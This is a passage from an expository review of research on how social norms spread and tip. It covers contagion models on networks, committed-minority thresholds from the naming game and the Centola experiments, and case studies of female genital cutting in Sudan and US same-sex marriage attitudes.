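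The first case is a ring that keeps all its local ties and has some random links added, where no one adopts below the threshold. The practice spreads along the ring from its starting point, forming a growing block of adopters. On a ring with only local ties, it must travel all the way round, so the time to reach everyone is proportional to *n*. With random links, the block eventually becomes long enough to start a new one elsewhere. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019), in a later version of the paper, prove that the time is then of order *n*<sup>2/3</sup>.

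A rough count explains the exponent. To start a new block, the existing one needs three links to the same distant spot, two to one person and one to that person's neighbour. This is Centola and Macy's bridge of width three. If the block contains *L* people, any given link from a distant person has about an *L*/*n* chance of landing in it. The three links could meet in about *n* places, so the expected number of complete bridges is roughly *n* × (*L*/*n*)<sup>3</sup>, or *L*<sup>3</sup>/*n*<sup>2</sup>, which reaches one when *L* is about *n*<sup>2/3</sup>.

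That result keeps all the local ties, so it doesn't yet address Centola and Macy's concern that long ties replace local ones. Eckles and colleagues therefore replace everyone's ties to their second-nearest neighbours with random links, keeping the average at four contacts. With a strict threshold, the practice would now stall, because the next person along the ring has only one adopting neighbour. So they let a person with one adopting contact adopt with a small probability *q* at each step. The block of adopters then grows slowly along the ring, at a speed set by *q*. A distant person who happens to have two links into the block adopts and starts a new block, which grows in the same way. This first happens once the original block has about √*n* members, so the time is of order √*n*/*q*.

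For a population of 1,000,000, these formulas give:

| Network and rule | Time grows as | Steps for *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Local ties only, strict threshold | *n* | 1,000,000 |
| All local ties kept, random links added, strict threshold | *n*<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Half the local ties replaced, *q* = 1% | √*n*/*q* | 100,000 |
| Half the local ties replaced, *q* = 0.1% | √*n*/*q* | 1,000,000 |

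The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Including those from the proven upper bound raises the 10,000 steps to about 140,000. A purely local ring where each member has six contacts would still need about 250,000. The last row shows that long ties stop helping when early adoption is too rare, roughly when *q* falls to 1/√*n*.

In simulations with 1,000 people, Eckles and colleagues found that the practice spread faster on the network with random links than on the purely local ring when *q* was above 0.0074, and slower when it was below. Because this 0.74% probability applies at every step, someone with one adopting contact has about a 52% chance of having adopted after 100 steps and about a 98% chance after 500, which is how long a strict contagion takes to go round a ring of that size.

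The result holds only if enough people adopt early and adopters rarely change back. Higher thresholds require more early adoption, with *q* of order *n*<sup>−1/θ</sup>. For a million people, that is 0.1% with a threshold of two, 1% with three and about 3% with four. Centola and Macy had made thresholds partly random and still found that long ties slowed complex contagion. Eckles and colleagues explain that people in those simulations reconsidered at every step, so anyone who adopted early was likely to change back before a second contact adopted. Their proof requires the chance of changing back to be well below 1/√*n* per step, which is 0.1% for a million people.

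This condition is more plausible for some norms than for others. A newspaper that has changed its stylebook will probably not change it back the next week, but someone who voices an unpopular moral view and finds that only one friend agrees can stop voicing it the next day.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real social networks, including those of 175 villages in China and 40 American colleges. They set *q* at 5% and compared several ways of changing each network. In every set of networks, adding random links helped the practice reach 90% of people sooner than adding the same number of links between people with contacts in common. In the Chinese villages, 10% more random links sped up the spread more than 25% more local ones. The changed networks kept at least 90% of their original ties, so the simulations support adding long ties to an existing community. They are weaker evidence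 about communities where long ties have replaced most local ones.

### Reach and reinforcement

Clustered networks helped behaviour spread in Centola's experiment, while long ties helped it spread in the simulations by Eckles and colleagues. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> until a person has met *i* different adopters, and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> from the *i*th adopter onwards. Contagion is simple when the two probabilities are equal, and follows a strict threshold when *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 1. Adopters influence others only for a limited number of steps.

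In one example, everyone has six contacts, reinforcement begins with the third adopter, and three connected people have already adopted. In a random network, these three have 14 other contacts between them, each of whom sees one adopter. In a clustered ring, they have only six, of whom two see all three adopters, two see two, and two see one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 10% and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 60%, the first step adds about 1.9 adopters on average in the clustered network and 1.4 in the random one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> rises to 20%, the random network gains more, 2.8 against 2.6, because reaching more people then outweighs reaching a few of them repeatedly.

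Wan and colleagues simulated the full process for all combinations in which *p*<sub>2</sub> is at least as large as *p*<sub>1</sub>. When *p*<sub>1</sub> is low and *p*<sub>2</sub> is high, the practice spreads further in clustered networks than in random ones. For some other combinations, it spreads widely only in random networks. It fails in both kinds of network when both probabilities are low and takes over both when they are high enough, though it does so faster in random networks. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, the practice spread at least five percentage points further in clustered networks in only 22% of combinations.

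The point at which random networks begin to work has a simple formula. Someone who has just adopted from one contact has *k* − 1 others to influence, and the practice keeps going if at least one of them adopts on average. If adopters are influential for *T* steps, this requires

*p*<sub>1</sub> > 1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

With ten contacts, the minimum is about 11% if adopters can influence others for one step, but only about 2% if they can do so for five. A visible and lasting change, such as a new term on an organisation's website, can therefore spread through long ties even if each viewing persuades hardly anyone. In Centola's experiment, by contrast, each person had few contacts and, Wan and colleagues presume, influenced them only briefly after registering. They argue that clustering helps under the conditions of that experiment.

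The 22% is a share of the area of a graph, and real behaviours need not be spread evenly over it. Wan and colleagues argue that clustered networks do better even less often in practice, because this requires a reinforced probability nearly twice the basic one, and studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. But the studies that Eckles and colleagues cite on this point concern viral marketing, sharing on Facebook, social advertising and Centola's forum, all of which take little effort or risk. Ratios could be much higher for acts that put a reputation or a job at risk, and clustered networks would then do better in Wan and colleagues' own model.

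### What makes a norm need reinforcement

*What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) measured the threshold that has so far been assumed. Its 399 participants chose between a sure 100 points and a "product", an urn of coloured balls that paid either 300 points or nothing. For each urn, they said whether they would adopt it if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. Among those who would adopt at all, the average number of peers needed was 0.3 when the urn was attractive and fully visible, 1.8 when it was unattractive, and 1.6 when it was attractive but half its balls were hidden. The same person can therefore treat one choice as a simple contagion and another as a complex one.

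For every urn, some people still needed to see only one peer choose it, or none, before choosing it themselves. When Lazzaro and colleagues put the measured thresholds into simulated networks, long ties never reduced adoption. They increased it most when thresholds were intermediate and made no difference for the least attractive urns, which hardly spread on any network. This supports Eckles and colleagues, at least for gambles, where other people's choices are useful only as information. People who break a norm also risk disapproval, which the experiment did not include.

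Lorenzetti and colleagues model social pressure without thresholds. At each turn, a randomly chosen person copies a contact with probability *q*, which here stands for the strength of conformism, and otherwise compares payoffs. People gain only when they follow the same norm as those they deal with, and they gain a little more if that norm is the new one. This extra gain is the new norm's "convenience", and a costly norm is one with little convenience.

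Lorenzetti and colleagues modeled a new norm that starts in a compact cluster of 10% of the population. Each person had ten contacts, mostly local, and the share of long ties varied. When the new norm was highly convenient and conformism was weak, more long ties made change faster, as in simple contagion. When convenience was low and conformism was strong, adding long ties sped change up at first and then slowed it down. Centola and Macy had found the same U-shape for low thresholds, and Lorenzetti and colleagues take it as a sign of complex contagion. Although people in the model do not count adopters, highly convenient norms under weak conformism spread as though one contact were enough, and inconvenient norms under strong conformism spread as though people needed several.

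In conformist populations, the new norm took longer to reach the level from which it usually succeeded, but the remaining people then switched faster. In less conformist ones, it reached that level sooner but finished spreading more slowly, because people kept changing their minds. Lorenzetti and colleagues warn that similar curves in real societies don't prove that the same process produced them. In networks where a few people had very many contacts, the clear boundary between success and failure disappeared, and the outcome depended heavily on whether a well-connected person was among the first adopters.

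### A new spelling and a moral stance

These accounts mostly agree about low-risk changes of wording, such as writing "Kyiv" instead of "Kiev", which a blogger can copy from a single source. Centola and Macy would class this as simple contagion, Wan and colleagues would expect it to take over any kind of network if enough readers copy it the first time they see it, and all of them would expect links between distant groups to speed it up. Their predictions differ when the wording is controversial. If using a new term marks the writer as belonging to one side, Centola and Macy's argument about legitimacy applies, and the term may spread within a close-knit group while outsiders who see it once ignore it. Research reviewed by Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* suggests that political hashtags on Twitter needed exposure from several sources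 to spread, while more ordinary content often did not.

The predictions differ more for a risky moral stance, such as publicly refusing to take part in a practice that one's neighbours expect. Centola and Macy would expect the stance to grow inside clusters and cross between them only over wide bridges, so it could spread through one community and never leave it. Lorenzetti and colleagues would expect a slow start, followed by a rapid switch if the new norm spreads far enough. Eckles and colleagues would expect long ties to help here too, provided that a few people adopt the stance after seeing a single contact do so, and keep to it. If one such person in a distant town keeps to it until a second person joins, a new cluster can form.

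The disagreement depends on two rates: how often people adopt a socially risky stance when only one of their contacts has adopted it, and how often those people later abandon it. The forum and urn experiments measured responses to a single source for low-stakes choices among anonymous peers. Neither measured how often people abandon a stance that others disapprove of. People with only one adopting contact are probably less likely to adopt a risky stance than a new spelling, and quicker to give it up. If so, Centola and Macy's account would be a better guide to moral norms than to most changes of wording.

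## How large must a committed minority be to overturn a norm?

Members of a committed minority use the new norm whatever others do, while other early adopters often drop a risky stance when nobody joins them. Adoption therefore can't fall below the committed minority's share of the population. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that overturns an established norm. Published estimates range from 0.3% to 40% of the population, mostly because researchers make different assumptions about everyone else.

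### The naming game

The best-known theoretical figure, 10%, comes from the naming game, a model of how people who meet only in pairs settle on one word for a thing. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives the rules. Each person keeps a list of names. At every step, a random speaker says one name from their list to a random listener, inventing one if the list is empty. If the listener doesn't know the name, they add it to their list. If they do know it, both delete every other name. The whole population ends up with one name, even though nobody aims at general agreement.

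In most models of this kind, agreement lasts forever once people reach it, as *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) points out. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, asked what would break it. They started everyone on an old name except for a share *s* who say only the new name and never change their lists. Let *b* be the share of people with only the old name, *a* the share who have converted to only the new one, and *m* the share with both. Then

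d*b*/d*t* = −(*a* + *s*)*b* + *mb* + *m*².

The first term counts people who know only the old name and learn the new one from someone who uses only the new name, so that they now know both. The other terms give the net effect of meetings involving people who know both names, most of whom go back to the old name while it is common. In effect, a person has to hear the new name twice in a row to convert, so the naming game contains a mild form of complex contagion.

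Solving the equations shows where the population settles:

| Committed to the new name | Only the old name | Both names | Converted to the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 74.1% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 9.789% | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Everyone converts once the committed minority exceeds 9.789% of the population. Just below that share, nearly two thirds of people still know only the old name.

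These results are for an infinite population. In a finite one, even a small minority will eventually win through a chance run of favorable meetings, but the wait grows exponentially with population size. Xie and colleagues estimate it as roughly exp[(0.098 − *s*)<sup>1.65</sup>*N*] for *N* people. By that estimate, with 5% committed, growing the population from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the wait by about 10<sup>26</sup>. A committed share too small to overturn a norm in a country may therefore still be enough in a committee. Above the critical share, the time grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

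The exact figure depends on details of the rules. *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models* (2011) puts it at 8%, plus or minus one percentage point, based on the share at which waiting times in finite populations drop. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* found that it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates their list after each meeting. It also found that activists who speak more often than other people need about a tenth as many people, and that divided communities are harder to convert. The outcome in the model depends on the minority's share of what people hear, which for written language would be its share of what people read.

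Commitment can also weaken. *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation* (Niu, Doyle and colleagues, 2017) gives each committed person a strength of commitment that can wear down or build up. In the original game, commitment is infinitely strong. Meetings with people who hold the opposing opinion wear commitment down, so a minority needs more committed people when their commitment is weaker (*Network resilience*, 2020). If commitment varies from person to person, a minority whose commitment is wearing down needs to be larger still.

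The existence of a critical share depends less on a model's assumptions than its value does. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, varied how likely people who hold both names are to say one over the other, and how firmly they hold on to both. They still found a critical share, above which change was fast and below which it took exponentially long.

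### Naming a face for ten cents

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. All members of a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the software paired them at random, and both partners typed a name for the person pictured. Each partner earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but never learned who the partner was. They earned nothing for agreement across the group.

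In the first phase, each group settled on its own name. Centola and colleagues considered a name established once all players, with at most two exceptions, used it. Confederates, who followed the researchers' instructions, were in the groups from the start but normally typed nothing during this phase. In two of the five trials, they all typed the same preset name to speed up agreement. Once a group had its convention, all its confederates began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and continued until the end. The researchers chose new names that had often become the convention in earlier studies, so that the new name was no odder than the established one.

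Each trial compared a group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the members with one in which they made up 25% or more. In the five groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In all five groups at or above 25%, most of the other players adopted it. Adoption ranged from 72% to 100% where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and was 100% where they made up 31%. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

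This is strong evidence that a critical mass exists for conventions of this kind, because the researchers set the size of the minority themselves. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is 25%, because the largest minority that failed was 21%, the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and nothing in between was tested. A group of 20 doesn't allow a size in between, since four people are 20% and five are 25%. The trials were also short, averaging 45 rounds. According to Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold is not sharp over such short periods and could lie anywhere from 20% to 30%.

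### Why 24% and not 10%

Centola and colleagues had predicted the result with a model that differs from Xie and colleagues' only in that uncommitted people remember the last *M* names they heard and say the most common one. They estimated from earlier experiments that *M* was 12, and values from 9 to 13 correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices in this one. Guessing that everyone will repeat the group's usual name would also often be right, which makes the 80% less impressive.

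In simulations of 1,000 people who remember 12 names, the critical mass lies between 24.1% and 24.2%. Granovetter's curve gives the same answer. If a share *x* of all the names in use are new, let *F*(*x*) be the chance that most of a person's last 12 names were new, with ties broken at random. The share of new names at the next step is then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*F*(*r*(*t*)).

This curve stays above the diagonal only when *s* exceeds 24.2%. At that point, about 10% of the uncommitted people are using the new name because they happened to meet an unusual run of partners, and their use of it leads the rest to adopt it.

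Longer memories make such runs rarer. With a memory of four names, *F*(*x*) is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, the same curve as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, and the critical mass is one ninth, or 11%. With a memory of 100 names, the critical mass is 40%. This effect of memory length probably explains most of the gap between the two models. In the naming game, one successful exchange deletes every other name from both people's lists, so people behave as if their memories were very short.

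Population size hardly affects the critical mass in Centola and colleagues' model. It stays at 24.2% in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 people, and smaller groups only add some random variation. If each person has just ten contacts, the critical mass drops slightly but stays above 20%.

### How a few per cent could be enough

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) cites Iacopini and colleagues' (2022) extension of the naming game, in which people may meet in groups as well as pairs. In that model, minorities under 3% can overturn a convention across a wide range of conditions, and in some cases 0.3% is enough. Surprisingly, this happens when people are more resistant to influence.

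In a simple version of the model, two people who agree on a name delete their other names only with probability β. When most people use the old name, someone who knows both names listens once and speaks once per unit of time. They lose the new name at a rate of 1.5β, because they hear the old name about once and say it successfully half the time. They pass the new name to someone else at a rate of 0.5. If β is below one third, people learn the new name faster than they forget it, even with nobody committed to it. If β is just above one third, a tiny committed group can be enough to make the new name spread.

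Resistance in this model means resistance to forgetting, which helps the minority. In Centola and colleagues' model, a long memory hinders the minority because it is full of the old name. Which model is more realistic depends on the norm. A writer can easily remember two spellings for years, but it is harder to imagine someone holding two opposed moral rules and voicing each half the time.

Shymanski and colleagues studied committed minorities that move around. Their simulated people live on a grid or a mostly local network and adopt whichever convention has been more common among their neighbours, counting both the present and a remembered period. Committed people sometimes swap places with a neighbour. The critical mass, defined as the committed share at which half of the population ends up with the new convention, is about 25% if committed people stay put. If they move even slightly, it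 falls by roughly a factor of ten, because scattered committed people sometimes gather around the same person and outnumber the neighbours who follow the old convention.

Longer memories raised the critical mass in this model too, with diminishing effect, while population size and the type of network made little difference. Longer runs lowered the critical mass, because the new convention took over in most configurations given enough time. Doubling the committed share cut the time required to about a third. In the naming game, by contrast, a minority below the critical share in a large population would take practically forever to overturn the convention.

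### Stuck with a norm that most people dislike

A norm can also persist after most people have stopped wanting it, because the first people to abandon it face a penalty. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 participants in 54 small societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which became the norm. Their payoffs then switched to favour green, one person at a time in random order, until green was better for everyone. When partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour.

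Suppose that a share *q* of people choose green, that *b* is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers, and that the penalty is *p* times the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². For blue it is *pq*². Green is the better choice once *b* exceeds the difference, *p*(1 − 2*q*), which happens when

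*q* > 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold. Below it, choosing green is worthwhile only for people who think their own example will speed up the change. If they expect their example to bring the change forward by γ periods, their personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*, and people for whom this is zero or less will go first. If γ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of people would go first with a tipping threshold of 30%, but practically nobody would with one of 43%. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would abandon blue when the tipping threshold was below 35%, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above it.

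The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of societies. Everyone knew how and when preferences were shifting, so Kuran's hidden preferences cannot explain why some societies stayed with blue. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and the harmful norm survived. People who started a change tended to be more willing than others to take risks, and they tended to dislike conformity more.

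Nobody in these societies was committed in advance. To overturn a norm, such a society needs either enough people willing to bear the early losses or a lower penalty for nonconformity, and the results suggest that groups don't reliably choose to lower the penalty.

### When the alternative belongs to the other side

In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022), Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar coordination game around the 2020 US presidential election. Each group was all Republicans or all Democrats, and members earned money by making the same choice as a random partner. Once a group had a norm, the researchers picked some members at random and changed their payoffs so that the other option always paid them more. The rest still earned money by matching their partner.

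Some groups chose between options with the neutral labels @ and #, and others between partisan images of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden. The images did not affect anyone's pay. Ehret and colleagues measured spillover, which is 0 if only as many people end up choosing the alternative as the researchers had targeted, and 1 if everyone does. Spillover averaged 0.69 with the neutral labels and slightly below 0 with the partisan images, where it was not statistically distinguishable from 0.

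At first, the images helped groups agree. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden, faster than the groups with neutral labels settled on a symbol. After the payoffs changed, some of the targeted members picked the rival's picture for the money, and others refused. The groups were still split at the end, and players kept losing money when their choices didn't match.

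No member of the other party was present to argue or punish, so the meaning of the pictures was enough to prevent tipping. If readers associate a new term with a political side, more supporters might make its political meaning clearer, and opponents could then resist it more firmly. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a related conclusion from a threshold model, in which the same intervention can start a cascade, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and the burden of adopting.

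### Is 25% a general law?

Popular accounts of the 10 and 25 percent figures go well beyond the research. RPI's *Minority Rules* (2011), the university's press release on Xie and colleagues' paper, quoted coauthor Boleslaw Szymanski as saying that above 10 percent, "the idea spreads like flame." He compared the process to the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* uses campaigns for legal marijuana and same-sex marriage to introduce Centola and colleagues' later experiment. The researchers state that they do not expect 25 percent to be universal.

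The estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 3% | Naming game with people slow to drop a name | Committed people |
| 7% to 10% | Naming game, basic rules and close variants | Committed people |
| A few per cent, or about 25% | Shymanski and colleagues, with and without movement | Committed people needed for half the population to adopt in a limited time |
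| 21% to 25% | Centola and colleagues' experiment | Confederates among players paid to match |
| 35% | Andreoni and colleagues' prediction | The highest tipping threshold at which a society still changes by itself |
| 30% to 40% | Earlier studies of gender in organisations, cited by Centola and colleagues | A group's share of an organisation, whose members need not all be committed to one change |

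Centola and colleagues cite the 30% figure from studies of gender conventions as support for their estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Those studies grew out of work on women's share of positions in companies and parliaments, and the women on a board don't all campaign for the same thing, as members of a committed minority do.

The experiment also left out much of what makes norms hard to change, because its names were arbitrary and no player had a reason to care which one won. Centola and colleagues added preferences to their model by letting people weigh how often they had seen a name against how much they liked it. They report that a bias towards the old convention requires only marginally larger minorities, but the curve used above suggests a bigger effect. A preference for the old convention just strong enough to settle ties raises the critical mass from 24% to 29%, and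 liking it twice as much as the new one raises it to about 43%. If people like the new one twice as much, just under 10% is enough. A plausible range of preferences can therefore produce almost any figure in the table, without any change in how people influence each other.

There was no organised opposition either. By the same calculation, if 10% of people always use the old name, the critical mass rises by only about one percentage point, and if 25% do, it rises to about 29%. Stubbornness alone is therefore a smaller obstacle than a widespread preference. *Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023) reports that when several rival opinions have committed supporters, the tipping point for the leading opinion depends on how the other committed supporters are divided among its rivals. Real opponents can also shame converts, appeal to authority or recruit supporters of their own, which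 these models leave out.

Finally, players lost money every time they failed to match a stranger whom they could not avoid. That pressure protects the old convention while the minority is small and speeds the switch once it is large, so it probably makes the threshold sharper than it would be in other settings. Readers understand both "Kiev" and "Kyiv", so writers have little incentive to match each other, and the two spellings could coexist for a long time at almost any ratio. Moral norms carry stronger pressure, but it comes from other people's approval, and people can often choose whose approval they seek. Dissenters may look for friends who agree with them, and conformists may avoid dissenters. If a committed quarter of the population talked mostly among themselves, everyone else would hear from them much less than a quarter of the time.

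## Do real changes of norm show tipping points?

In the laboratory, researchers could set the size of a minority and watch what happened. For whole societies, they usually have only records of behaviour or survey answers, so they look for patterns that a tipping point would produce. If people conform strongly enough, a mixture of old and new behaviour is unstable. In most communities, either almost nobody or almost everybody should then have adopted the new behaviour, and a community that changes should move quickly from one extreme to the other.

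### Other reasons for a norm to change

Speed alone doesn't prove tipping, because norms can change even if nobody copies anyone. One way is cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place, slowly changing the population's average view. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in sixty is replaced each year. Even if every new adult held the new view and nobody who died did, the share holding it would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year. If 70% of new adults and 30% of those who died held it, the rise would be 0.7 points a year. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) point out in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* that opinion can move much faster, and among a broader range of people, when individuals change their minds.

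A shock such as a war can also make everyone change at once, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine apparently did with the pronunciation of "Kyiv". Laws and institutions can change behaviour by punishing the old practice or making the new one official.

| Cause | Speed of change | Who changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping | Slow, then fast, without an outside cause of matching size | Adults of all ages, after others around them |
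| Cohort replacement | At most about 1.7 points a year | Hardly anyone, since younger adults simply differ from older ones |
| Shock | Fast straight after the event, then level | Adults of all ages, together |
| Law or institution | Fast when the rule takes effect | People subject to the rule, but not their neighbours across the border |

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

Female genital cutting is any procedure that removes or injures part of the external female genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no documented health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. Many development agencies have treated it as a norm that persists because families want their daughters to be able to marry. In 2015, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested that view in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*.

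They began with a simple model of it. Families who cut their daughters also want cut wives for their sons, and other families want uncut wives. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. A successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, and cutting costs it *c*, which is less than *b*. If a share *x* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *xb* − *c* and one that doesn't can expect (1 − *x*)*b*. The two are equal when

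*x* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

If more than this share of families practise cutting, families do better by cutting and it spreads to everyone, but if fewer do, it disappears. For example, if the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the tipping point is 60%, so a programme that persuaded just over 40% of families to stop together could lead the rest to follow. Agencies have used this reasoning to organise festivals where families publicly declare that they have stopped.

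The model predicts that each community will have a cutting rate near 0 or near 100%. Parents might hide the practice from officials, so Efferson and colleagues tested this without relying on them. In the summer of 2013, they sent photographers and doctors to one school in each of 45 communities in Gezira state. About 2,300 girls were starting primary school at these schools. Families in Gezira usually have girls cut in the holiday before school starts or earlier, and almost always put henna on a girl's feet at the time. They use henna on young girls for no other occasion, and traces stay on the toenails for weeks. The photographers photographed the girls' feet, and the doctors added a question about cutting to the usual medical examination.

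One community had an estimated rate of 100%. The other 44 had rates between the extremes. The researchers ranked all 45 by rate and found no gap separating communities that cut from communities that didn't. They also compared three statistical models, which assumed the same underlying rate for all communities, two types of community, or a separate rate for each community. The third model fitted so much better that it received over 99.9% of the statistical weight, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

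A mixed community might contain two separate groups of intermarrying families, one with a cutting norm and one without. To address this objection, Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Every community had some people who said yes and some who said no. The researchers then extended their model to let families sort themselves into separate marriage pools and choose whether to insist on a match, but it still had no stable mixture.

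They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposed norms should have produced two peaks in the scores, one on each side of neutral, but there was a single peak close to neutral. The scores did reflect something real, since communities with more favourable associations with uncut girls tended to have lower cutting rates.

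This is strong evidence against the simple tipping account in Gezira, though it comes from one state at one time. A community abandoning the practice would look mixed during the transition. But for that to explain nearly all 45 communities, most would have to be in transition at once, which is likely only if the transition is slow. The study also provides little evidence on whether public declarations work. Efferson told Rasha Dewedar of SciDev.Net that it had not tested any interventions.

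Neighbours' behaviour can still matter where there is no tipping point. In Senegal, *Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* found that girls were likely to undergo cutting in communities where more than 30% of women had been cut, and it attributes this to peer pressure and the risk of exclusion.

### How people can conform without tipping

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, explain how widespread conformity can produce a lasting mix of families who cut their daughters and families who don't. Families may all want to fit in but disagree about cutting, because some worry about the health risks while others believe that a girl needs it to grow up morally upright. They therefore differ in how many others must stop before they do, and the share who don't cut follows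 Granovetter's rule, *q*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*q*(*t*)). The shape of *F* determines whether there is a tipping point.

For example, suppose that 10% of families never cut, 20% always do, and the other 70% have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Then

*q*(*t* + 1) = 0.1 + 0.7*q*(*t*).

Whatever share of families cut at the start, this community settles with one third not cutting. It has no tipping point, even though seven in ten families respond to what others do.

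If a programme persuaded a random 10% of families to stop for good, the share not cutting would rise from 33% to 51%. About 7 of those 18 points would be the persuaded families themselves, and the rest would be other families responding to them, so social influence would more than double the programme's effect. But if the persuaded families returned to their old views, the community would drift back to 33%, unlike a community that had passed a tipping point and abandoned the practice.

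The effect also depends on which families the programme persuades. The 10% most open to stopping never cut anyway, so persuading them would change nothing. Persuading the 10% most attached to cutting would raise the share not cutting to 67%. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr prove more generally that, if everyone the programme approaches responds, a random group produces at least as much further change as an amenable one, and a resistant group at least as much as a random one.

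But the researchers had found in 122 Sudanese communities that the most attached families are also the hardest to persuade. Adding this to the model removes much of the benefit of approaching them. With homophily, it is usually best to approach a random group, because this puts some families who have stopped into each part of the population. Programmes have traditionally worked with people who already favoured abandonment, who are probably the worst group for starting a cascade. But in the simulations, the views people held beforehand mattered more than any choice the programme made.

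Other studies reach similar conclusions. In *Persistent norms and tipping points*, Novak (2017) uses data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso born between 1949 and 1995. She argues that differences between households make a tipping point uncertain, and that rates can remain stable at intermediate levels. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, a study of an Arsi Oromo community, also questions whether the marriage model applies there and reports that public declarations have a mixed record.

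A practice that marks a group's identity is even harder to tip. In 1956 a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, whom many people saw as tools of the colonial government, banned female genital cutting. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr added a wish to differ from another group to their model. Two groups could then settle on different practices, and persuading some people usually led fewer others to change.

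### Same-sex marriage in the United States

*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of US adults since 1972, and 187 from a long-running election survey. No attitude had changed more, or more quickly, than views of same-sex marriage. The share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. Over a longer period, support for legal abortion when a poor woman can't afford more children fell only from 48.9% to 43.9%.

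Burge (2019) gives General Social Survey figures for the years in between, with a slightly higher starting point:

| Period | Support for same-sex marriage | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2004 | 12.4% to 29.6% | 1.1 points |
| 2004 to 2010 | 29.6% to 46.4% | 2.8 points |
| 2010 to 2014 | 46.4% to 56.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2014 to 2018 | 56.5% to about 67% | about 2.5 points |

After 2004, support rose faster than cohort replacement could have raised it even in the extreme case above. Lee and Mutz (2018) cite one poll series that rose 29 points in 11 years and another that rose 19 points in 14. Cohort replacement alone could produce even the slower rise only if support were about 80 points higher among new adults than among those who were dying.

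Researchers can estimate how much each process contributed by fitting a line to the survey answers:

support = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × survey year + *b*<sub>2</sub> × year of birth.

The change within cohorts is *b*<sub>1</sub> multiplied by the number of years between the first and last surveys, and the change due to cohort replacement is *b*<sub>2</sub> multiplied by the rise in the average year of birth. Kranjac and Wagmiller review earlier studies of attitudes towards same-sex relationships and conclude that change within cohorts mattered much more than cohort replacement, and that this held across age, sex, education and religion. Rosenfeld likewise finds that all birth cohorts began to move towards accepting gay rights in 1992.

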